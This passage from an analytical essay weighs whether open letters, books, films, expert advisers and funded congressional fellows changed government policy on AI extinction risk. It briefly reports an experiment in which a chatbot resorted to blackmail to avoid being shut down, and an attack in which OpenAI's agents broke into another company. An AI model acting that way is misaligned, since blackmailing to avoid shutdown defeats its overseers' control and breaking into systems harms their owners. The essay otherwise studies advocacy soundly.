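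These qualities have kept the statement in use. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a sign that experts see the danger as growing, and campaigners still quote it to lawmakers. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026), Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, argued for a ban partly on the grounds that the AI companies' own chief executives had warned of extinction. But the same qualities mean that nobody can test whether a government has complied, since a minister can call extinction risk a priority and do nothing else.

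### Did the 2023 statements lead to the Bletchley summit and the executive order?

In the autumn of 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Both countries also announced AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. These are the largest policy changes that campaigners could trace to the two letters. The timing fits, but earlier events weaken the case that the letters caused them.

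| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 13 March 2023 | Britain announces a taskforce on the large models behind such systems |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | The pause letter appears |
| 4 May | The White House hosts the heads of leading AI companies |
| 23 May | A US research plan mentions existential risk from AI |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
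| 30 May | The extinction statement appears |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit |
| 30 October | Biden signs the executive order |
| 1–2 November | The Bletchley summit takes place, and both institutes are public |

Sunak shared the extinction statement online and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this." The government announced the summit eight days after the statement, but governments seldom conceive and announce an international summit that quickly. Sunak had also discussed existential threats with three of the statement's most powerful signatories the week before it was published. The statement may still have helped him justify the summit and define its subject, but even that influence is hard to separate from the private meeting's, since the same executives signed the statement and attended the meeting.

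The Center for AI Safety noted a change in Washington too. Biden's press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction that spring, after the pause letter came out, so the letter had not yet made the subject respectable there. By June the administration had a research plan that called for work on existential risk, but the White House had published it a week before the extinction statement, and officials had begun revising it well before the pause letter.

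The British institute grew out of the taskforce, which ministers announced nine days before the pause letter. The taskforce was first meant to build national capability in AI and help public services use it safely. By the autumn it was mainly testing models for severe dangers. The letters came too late to prompt its creation, but they may have helped to change its direction, as may GPT-4, Hinton's warnings and the advice of the specialists whom ministers brought in.

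The best argument that the pause letter influenced Biden's executive order is the similarity between their texts. Besides a pause, the Future of Life Institute had asked governments to track highly capable systems and large concentrations of computing power. The order required companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters. This is the closest match in the order, although researchers had proposed monitoring computing power before the letter. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

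ChatGPT is the obvious alternative explanation for the governments' actions, and it also helps to explain why people wrote the letters and why newspapers covered them. Both governments would very probably have done something about AI in 2023 without either letter. The letters more likely influenced which subjects the governments chose to address. *Big bang, low bar* records that officials in the White House and Downing Street were discussing existential risk before the summit, and that three of the four summit sessions on risks concerned dangers of that kind. That agenda would have seemed eccentric two years earlier.

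### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published a 30-word Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It was brief, like the extinction statement, but it also called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The organisers also sought signatories well beyond science. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry, five Nobel laureates, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, a former head of the US armed forces. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 names on the first day, and the Center for AI Safety later reported more than 50,000.

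Signatories still disagreed about what the statement called for. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the institute published a poll with the statement, in which 64 per cent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Critics mostly called the idea unworkable. Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said an American moratorium would hand "an enormous advantage to China".

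No legislature took up the 2025 letter's demand for almost eleven months. Then Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September 2026, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled an American one on 23 September. Miotti presents the letter as part of the political momentum behind a ban. The coalition did last. Sanders attended a conference on the subject alongside Bannon that month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

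But more recent events explain the timing better. That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and in the weeks before the American bill an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning of extinction. The American sponsors also wanted a permanent ban, whereas the 2025 signatories set conditions for lifting theirs. The letter probably made "ban superintelligence" a familiar demand that politicians could adopt when public alarm rose.

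Those in power had not backed a ban on superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Trump told the United Nations the day before the bill appeared, "We will only encourage superintelligence". The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called that September for "pacing" AI development, which is much weaker than a ban.

### Hype, self-interest and distraction

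Some critics think these letters did harm. When the extinction statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy, since an executive who warns that a product could end humanity is also advertising its power. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth, and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer. Their explanation is still more plausible, because investors could see that millions of people were using the product.

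The charge of self-interest applies to the two 2023 letters for different reasons. A halt on training anything beyond GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI while its weaker rivals caught up, and a few of those rivals signed. The extinction statement gave the leading companies a chance to look responsible without changing what they did. These are reasons to give the executives' signatures less weight as evidence of how large the danger is, but they don't apply to the many academics who signed and had nothing to sell.

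A more serious complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and fraud. The journal *Nature* made this case in a June 2023 editorial, and a House of Lords committee later warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how researchers who study present harms felt that the pause letter had pushed their work aside. The Future of Life Institute replied that the two concerns were compatible and that it had supported rules on present harms.

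*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments testing the complaint that warnings about existential risk draw attention away from present harms. The experiments involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about either the existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. Those who read about existential risks became more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, but they did not consistently worry less about immediate harms. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

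In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this result. Together, the experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI that a few frightening headlines can use up. They did not test the effects of a year of such headlines, or how ministers decide to use officials' time.

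*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as unsettled. The evidence on governments is mixed. Biden's order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as the most capable models. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the critics feared. The Bletchley summit fits their complaint better, since only one of its four sessions on risks dealt with issues such as democracy, fairness and human rights. Its organisers said existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle those.

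## Do books, films and public events change policy?

A book can lay out a whole argument, and a film can make people feel what a disaster would be like. Either can influence a government by persuading a few people in power, or by reaching so many voters that politicians feel safer talking about the danger. Persuading one powerful reader can be enough, and a speech or diary sometimes records the influence. Opinion polls can measure what voters thought, but not whether any politician acted on it.

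### Persuading a few powerful people

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals that conflict with human survival, and that its makers might get only one chance to prevent this. In August 2014, weeks after the book came out, Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He donated to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015. We can only guess whether the book influenced his donation, because he had told the broadcaster CNBC in June 2014, before it was published, that he invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on the dangers.

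Sam Altman praised the book in a blog post in February 2015. He and Musk, two of Bostrom's best-known readers, took the warning seriously, and that December they helped to found OpenAI, which builds the technology Bostrom warned about. Officials were less persuaded, and a White House report on AI in October 2016 discussed superintelligent machines but concluded that long-term worries about them should have little effect on current policy.

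Ord's *The Precipice* has a clearer link to a head of government. In *PM speech at the UN General Assembly* (Johnson, 2021), Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, compared humanity to a sixteen-year-old and quoted Ord by name: "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". The comparison comes from Ord's book, which Johnson did not mention. But he was seeking commitments on coal, cars, money and trees before the Glasgow climate summit. Ord had rated climate change a hundred times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe, and the speech's only reference to AI praised its use in growing food.

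The United Nations' *Human Development Report* for 2020 also carried a short essay by Ord on existential risk. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, hosted a discussion of the book, according to NTI's *Toby Ord on "The Precipice"*. These invitations show that policy organisations knew of Ord's work, but they aren't evidence that it led to a policy decision. Ord also advised officials directly, which makes the book's effect harder to isolate.

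The best-documented reaction by a powerful person is President Reagan's to *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas. He watched it at Camp David on 10 October 1983, six weeks before it aired. In *Diary Entry*, written that day, Reagan (1983) called the film "very effective" and said it "left me greatly depressed". But he concluded that the United States must do all it could to have a deterrent, which was already his policy.

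Overpeck (2012) adds in *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* that Reagan ordered faster research on missile defence and went ahead with the new missiles in Europe. Freeze campaigners opposed those missiles, and the experts behind the ABM Treaty had thought missile defences dangerous. The film upset Reagan, but he relied on his existing beliefs to decide how to respond.

David Craig, a professor at the University of Southern California, takes the opposite view in a book subtitled *How 'The Day After' Helped End the Cold War*, according to ABC 17 News. The film may have influenced Reagan slowly, but arms talks did not resume for more than a year after it aired. It also cannot have given him the idea of giving up land-based missiles in Europe, because he had offered to do so in 1981.

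### How 100 million viewers reacted

ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983 to about 100 million people, the largest audience any television film had attracted. Freeze campaigners obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties. Members of one doctors' group appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. Conservatives feared mass panic, and some psychiatrists advised people not to watch alone, but hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls. So many viewers rang the White House that its operators needed a day to count the calls.

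Researchers telephoned random samples of Americans before and after the broadcast of *The Day After*. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, report that the film did not transform views on weapons or nuclear war or start a new movement. The one surprising change was a rise in support for Reagan.

The film had little room to change minds. By 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze, though as many doubted that the Soviets would honour one. Expectations of nuclear war had also peaked in 1982, according to surveys cited in Powell's master's thesis. The film-makers had called their work apolitical and proposed no remedy, which left the government free to offer one. George Shultz, the secretary of state, appeared on ABC straight afterwards and said the film showed why America needed a deterrent.

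Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, dispute the impression left by the opinion polls. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, asking how much people thought about nuclear war and whether they believed their own political action could help prevent it. A viewer who already supported a freeze could answer both questions differently after the broadcast and still give pollsters the same answer about policy.

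### A book and a documentary about AI

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (16 September 2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that governments must stop its development. Soares is president of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a strategic disagreement behind the book. Some advocates think cautious language keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of it and might respond to a blunt warning.

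Some people with government experience read the book. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, said the issue "demands" attention, which is weaker than endorsing a ban. MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies release day* (2025) included praise from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was already one of the movement's main donors. Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviewed the book for the policy site Lawfare that December.

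None of this shows whether the strategy worked. A reader commenting on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, asked how MIRI knew which of its projects had succeeded. An employee, not speaking for the organisation, replied that the book "feels like a slam dunk" but offered no measure of its effects.

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Its director, Daniel Roher, was about to become a father and wanted to know what AI would mean for his child. More than 40 people spoke on camera, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their predictions ranged from catastrophe to utopia. One of them was Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group. He hoped the film would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change, according to WTOP News' *A group of Oscar winners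 set out to make the definitive AI documentary* (2026).

*The AI Doc* took $1.27 million in American cinemas, according to The Numbers. At ordinary ticket prices, that means roughly 100,000 people saw it there, about a thousandth of the audience for *The Day After*. Far more people could watch it once it reached Netflix on 15 September. Unlike the makers of *The Day After*, its promoters had a programme ready. On its page about the film, the Center for Humane Technology directs viewers to seven principles for laws and product design, and to a movement they can join.

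### What happened at a Harvard book talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous polls taken before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of the physics department, who raised counterarguments. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and the researchers could match both sets of answers for 89 of them.

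The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent, which the researchers report as a rise from 50 to 70 per cent. That overstates the typical change, because 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Another 29 went up and 6 went down, and the average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

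Attendees also said whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The share who agreed rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent. Attendees' average confidence in their risk estimates rose slightly, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

The changes differed greatly with how much people said they already knew about the subject.

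| Prior familiarity | People | Estimate rose | Unchanged | Estimate fell | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One other attendee had heard nothing about it before. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to weigh the counterarguments, but the 20 per cent whose estimates fell were only two people, too few to show a pattern. A safer conclusion is that newcomers' views changed most, as you would expect of people who had not yet settled on a view.

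The audience was far from typical, because people chose to attend a talk about a book with this title. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was already 50 per cent. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent, though nobody told them to assume companies would be unimpeded. Another 40 people answered only the first poll. If some skipped the second because the talk hadn't convinced them, the results exaggerate its effect.

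Kestin and Soares also had no control group, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed after a sceptic's talk, or simply because people were answering a second time. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Hoes and Gilardi's controlled experiments moved people's expectations the same way, so the direction of the change is believable. Kestin and Soares did not question anyone later, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. They also did not measure whether anyone contacted a legislator or voted differently, or whether any policy changed.

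### Paying online creators

Popular videos can reach far more people than a lecture, and by 2026 several groups were paying for them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for about a dozen experienced creators, some of whom had covered climate change or romance novels. During the programme, fellows had to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society, though not necessarily extinction. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

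ControlAI reached far more people by paying for collaborations and sponsorships than through its own YouTube videos. Its own videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, whereas a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. But views measure only attention, the outcome furthest from policy change, and the creator may not share the sponsor's fears. Hank Green, who made the SciShow deal, leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone.

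Creators also have a reason to exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until Spartz found a detail in the research paper that justified replacing "blackmail" with "murder" in the title. It then got 10 million views. Viewers who later learn that the video described a laboratory test may trust the next warning less.

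### Does public concern reach politicians?

Polls suggest that campaigners can easily get the public to agree with them. In July 2023, 70 per cent of American voters endorsed the Center for AI Safety's statement, though only about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates did the following year. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by 2026 surveys showed that most Americans favoured government rules for AI. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships.

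The ranking matters because a voter can agree with a pollster about many dangers but must choose one candidate. Most Americans supported the freeze, for example, and then re-elected Reagan, who opposed it. *The Day After* may have influenced individuals, since one student told the *New York Times* that the nuclear issue would be a major factor in their first vote. But there is no sign that enough people felt that way to threaten Reagan's re-election. Concern about extinction probably affects few votes by itself, although advocates may benefit if voters want AI companies restrained for other reasons.

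In September 2026, two months before the midterm elections, American politicians began to speak more freely about AI. Dozens of lawmakers promoted proposals on it, and Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on a daytime talk show, "This is scary stuff." The book was a year old by then. The documentary had left cinemas months earlier and reached Netflix only after the surge had begun. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (Hindustan Times) and *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) both link the surge to warnings from inside Anthropic.

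Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, said most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time, which makes it unlikely that a researcher's book had already persuaded many of them. The book and the film may still have made later warnings easier to understand, but nobody has measured this.

Public events gave politicians a place to state their positions. The Future of Life Institute held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September, where the scheduled speakers included senators from both parties and two union leaders. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar used the event to urge an end to the AI arms race. Eight days later, he and Sanders unveiled the superintelligence bill. Casar had already called for a ban online the day before the assembly, so the event did not change his mind, but it let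 him make the case in front of allies from other parts of politics.

By then, film-makers were also responding to events. In October, *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents' Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026) announced a Netflix documentary about the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Overpeck similarly concluded that the nuclear debate shaped *The Day After* and the public's response to it, but that the film did not change the terms of the debate.

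## What have expert advisers and funded government staff achieved?

Expert advisers reach officials directly, often while the officials are still deciding what a policy should contain, whereas books and films reach them as part of a general audience.

Governments request some of this advice by commissioning reports or calling experts before committees. Advocates also offer legislators help they lack, for instance by running a parliamentary group for them. Others work inside government. In a secondment, an employer lends a staff member to a public office. In a fellowship, an outside organisation chooses someone and often pays their salary. An appointment goes further by giving the outsider a government post with its own authority.

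Anyone can compare the date and text of a commissioned report with later policy. A fellow's influence is harder to trace because their work is combined with the rest of the office's, so there is often the least evidence of what the people with the closest access changed.

### Proposals that came too early

Toby Ord was advising British officials several years before *The Precipice* appeared. He belonged to a small team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity, that also included MacAskill and Belfield. In one year the team generated hundreds of policy ideas and held more than a dozen meetings with politicians, party advisers and civil servants. Access was easier to get than the team expected, but the officials set aside the overwhelming majority of the proposals without looking into them, usually because they would cost money or lose political goodwill. They rejected a proposal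 to build more disaster shelters as "too weird".

The team studied two ideas more closely and decided that both were premature. One was an international panel on the risks of biotechnology, modelled on the body that summarises climate research for governments. Climate scientists had largely agreed on the problem when their panel began, but biologists were still divided over whether anyone should do certain dangerous experiments. Biologists also had more to lose, because raising the alarm risked limits on their own research, whereas warnings about the climate had brought climate science more money. Steve Stedman, a former United Nations official, asked more than fifty experts about such a panel, found no senior figure willing to champion it, and returned the money he had left.

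The other idea was for a parliamentary science committee to hold an inquiry into unprecedented technological risks. This was attractive because the government must answer a committee's report in writing. But a committee mostly sums up what its witnesses tell it, and few people had studied what governments could do about existential risk. Even the researchers at Bostrom's institute disagreed about it, and experts persuade more easily when they are united, as they broadly were on missile defence.

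Politicians and civil servants in several departments read the team's report on technological risks, and the team was invited to write a chapter on existential risk for the Government Chief Scientist's annual report. The team named no policy that changed as a result.

### Britain's group for future generations

*Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024) compares official bodies that represent people not yet born. Hungary's commissioner could call for a halt to activities that damaged the environment and took up more than 200 substantial cases a year. Within about four years, a new government removed most of the office's powers. Israel let its commission lapse after one five-year term. Finland's parliamentary committee, which has little formal power, has lasted since 1993.

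The three researchers recommended that Britain start with an all-party parliamentary group (APPG), an informal club of MPs and peers that has no power over legislation. Jones helped to set up the APPG for Future Generations in 2017, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) supplied its first staff. The group was cheap to run. By its own account, it spent £38,000 in the fifteen months to May 2020, which paid for about one full-time worker and eleven events.

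Staff at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) count a House of Lords committee on risk planning as their main success. The Lords confirmed the committee in April 2020, and it resembled the inquiry that Ord's colleagues had given up on. Its members included the astronomer Martin Rees, who co-founded CSER, and Lord Browne, a CSER affiliate. Two CSER staff also testified, though they were among 85 witnesses, by the count of CSIC, a Cambridge engineering centre. One committee member said in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) that Rees's writing had encouraged them to join, and complained that British risk planning rarely extended more than two years ahead. Ministers said in the UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) that they agreed with "the spirit" of the committee's report.

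In *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (2025), a former organiser of the parliamentary group who posts online as weeatquince checked what had happened to these promises. The government now assesses some risks over five years instead of two and relies less on "reasonable worst-case scenarios", as the group had wanted. But its public risk register still leaves out very unlikely disasters such as a supervolcanic eruption or an AI catastrophe, although other official documents discuss AI. The new head of resilience has no statutory powers, and the spending rules have not changed.

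Weeatquince credits the group with half of the outside work behind these changes, and estimates a 67 per cent chance that they would not have happened without it. Few campaigners publish such estimates or later lower them, as Weeatquince did, but these are still guesses by someone who ran the campaign. The 67 per cent may be too high, because the Lords confirmed the committee in the first weeks of the Covid lockdown, when Parliament had an obvious reason to examine risk planning. The longer planning period is better evidence of influence because the group had asked for that specific change, although other organisations also pressed for the recommendations.

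The group also depended heavily on whoever ran it. When a new organiser took over, its work moved from pandemics and risk planning towards defence and Ukraine, although it officially followed its members' interests. In early 2024 that organiser had to step away because of a family emergency, and the group lapsed until late 2025.

Another of these organisations, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, also brought Ord's ideas to government. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) describe it as a channel for advice from prominent existential-risk scholars and say that its 2021 report for British policymakers repeated the AI recommendations in *The Precipice*. Ord's own influence is hard to separate from that of the think tank and the parliamentary group, since all three made similar arguments to the same government.

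Government appointments gave the community a more direct role. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) judged that researchers connected with effective altruism and focused on long-term risks "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. Staff at the AI safety institute, which grew out of a government taskforce, help decide which dangers to test for, so they have more influence than an adviser who only briefs a minister. But the appointments may have resulted from ministers' priorities as much as they shaped them, because a government that wanted to test models for severe dangers had few other specialists to hire.

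### An American law and the report it required

In 2022 Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2022) supported the bill and criticised the US government for never having made a coordinated assessment of such risks. Congress passed the Act that December as part of the annual defence bill.

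Title 6 of the U.S. Code defines existential risk as the potential for "an outcome that would result in human extinction". This is narrower than Bostrom's definition because it leaves out a permanent dictatorship or a collapse that people survive. The Act required the secretary of homeland security to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years. The secretary must also plan how to meet civilians' basic needs in a catastrophe.

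The department gave the assessment to a research centre that RAND, a large think tank, runs for the government. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) examined AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing, though the risks from space and from volcanoes were steady or falling. They found little evidence for estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is or how much harm it would do. They listed a pause in AI development as a possible precaution but did not recommend one, and mostly recommended more assessment, research and international discussion.

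Pielke (2024) writes in *Global Existential Risks* that the report by Willis and colleagues came out around the end of October 2024, ten months after the deadline. Congress had asked for estimates of likelihood, but the researchers chose not to focus on probabilities. Existing estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80 per cent, so a single figure would have been of little use to Congress.

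The community had connections at RAND. Willis and colleagues thank RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, for advice, and Politico describes him as a luminary of effective altruism. If those connections had dictated the findings, the conclusion about AI would probably have been bolder. If the community had any influence, it more likely came earlier, when senators decided to ask about extinction, but it is harder to establish who persuaded them. The Act legally required officials to study the danger and prepare for it, which they did late, but this does not show that they reduced the danger.

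### What officials think they can change

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who work on AI and biotechnology policy about how well governments handle catastrophic risks. The interviewees, who spoke to them between late 2019 and 2020, included civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and people from companies and non-profits. Nathan and Hyams sorted the answers into four themes.

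Under the theme of scepticism, the researchers reported that interviewees thought existing arrangements were inadequate and expected governments to improve them only after a disaster. In late 2019, months before Covid spread around the world, one senior adviser predicted that the world would treat pandemics as it had treated terrorism before the attacks of September 2001, and act too late.

On the theme of realism, interviewees said governments are held back because states put their own citizens first and public health agencies struggle to get steady funding for emergencies that may not come. But several did not blame everything on power politics. One compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time to think beyond the next task. Many also distrusted grand new systems designed from above.

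On the theme of influence, interviewees thought one person could achieve most by working on a new issue before politicians had taken sides, and by choosing the right words. One avoided the phrase "global catastrophic risk" because it scared senior leaders, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another had persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to take these risks more seriously, then helped the aide change a few words in a directive. The change directed a significant amount of money to ethics research. The interviewee said the member of Congress didn't really care about the issues or understand them.

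Interviewees were most hopeful about governance outside government, such as professional standards, codes of conduct and the conditions that research funders set. One pointed out that companies and universities reward scientists for profits and publications but give them little reason to work on safety policy. Another warned that strict rules in one country may lead businesses to move elsewhere.

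Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through contacts and referrals, and do not claim that the 16 people represent all policymakers. People who have spent a career in policy may also want to believe that individuals matter. The story about the directive is the most concrete evidence of influence in the study, but because it is anonymous, nobody can check the sum or the wording. One interviewee thought their most influential act might be a conversation with a future adviser to a government or investment fund, but said they would never know.

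### The dispute over Horizon's fellows

Congress has few staff with technical training, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service offers to provide more. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, the community's main funder, had effectively created Horizon the year before and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. More than a dozen fellows were working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

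The arrangement was lawful because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay the salaries of people working in Congress or the federal government. The American Association for the Advancement of Science funds congressional fellows too. Critics complained of conflicts of interest. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest. Open Philanthropy had given money to OpenAI, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would protect those companies from new rivals and that talk of extinction would draw attention away from present harms.

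Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the funder had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said the programme had no policy goals, did not select for belief in long-term risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Levine also argued that rules for the most capable models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller companies. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity.

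An Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022 weakens part of this reply. According to Politico, it said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks, though Horizon's later web page dropped that language. The document also promised ideological diversity and said candidates need not hold any particular view. This shows that the funder hoped to attract people who shared its concerns, but it doesn't show that Horizon rejected those who didn't.

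Placing a fellow in an office is evidence of access, but to show influence, someone would have to identify a provision that the office adopted because of the fellow. Open Philanthropy had advertised that fellows would help with "drafting legislation", and at least two fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI. The offices said that senators made their own decisions and that fellows worked under senior staff. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biosecurity and had little to do with AI. The Senate Commerce Committee later hired its fellow full-time, which suggests that it valued the help.

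Zwetsloot said he would prefer government offices to have their own permanent experts, so that nobody needed his fellowships. Both sides could support that. Until offices have such experts, banning funded fellows would leave many of them more dependent on company lobbyists, who also know the technology and have a more direct financial interest in the result.

### Should such a small field advise governments?

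Cremer and Kemp's objections extend beyond one funder's fellowships to the field itself. Both were insiders when their paper first appeared in 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer at Bostrom's institute at Oxford and Luke Kemp at CSER. They argue that the study of existential risk rests on three unusual beliefs. Transhumanism sees value in people becoming something more than human. Total utilitarianism says that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Strong longtermism says that in some decisions the effects on the distant future should come first. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Most of the field's researchers also work in a few rich places, and billionaires pay for much of their work.

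These beliefs can affect policy without anyone noticing. Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent end to technological progress is an existential catastrophe, even if humanity lives on comfortably for a billion years. An adviser who accepts this has a reason to support developing dangerous technologies, while someone who mainly wants people to survive might prefer to stop. Cremer and Kemp complain that Ord recommended research on safe AI instead of delaying AI. They also fear that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers, and point to Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance as a defence against technologies that could let a few people devastate civilisation.

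They propose that assemblies of ordinary citizens examine such policies before governments adopt them, and that the field recruit people with different values and backgrounds. They cite research suggesting that diverse groups make fewer mistakes than uniform ones.

The complaint about delay is dated, since many in the community have called for a pause or a ban since 2023. The objection to unrepresentative advisers is stronger, particularly when a policy sacrifices one thing people value for another, but it weakens when the aim is to prevent billions of deaths. Cremer and Kemp themselves expect most people to agree that extinction is worth avoiding. British officials also turned down most of what Ord's team offered them, so the advisers had little control over the government. But officials can judge advice well only if they know where it comes from and can consult other people.

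### A case for action that leaves out future generations

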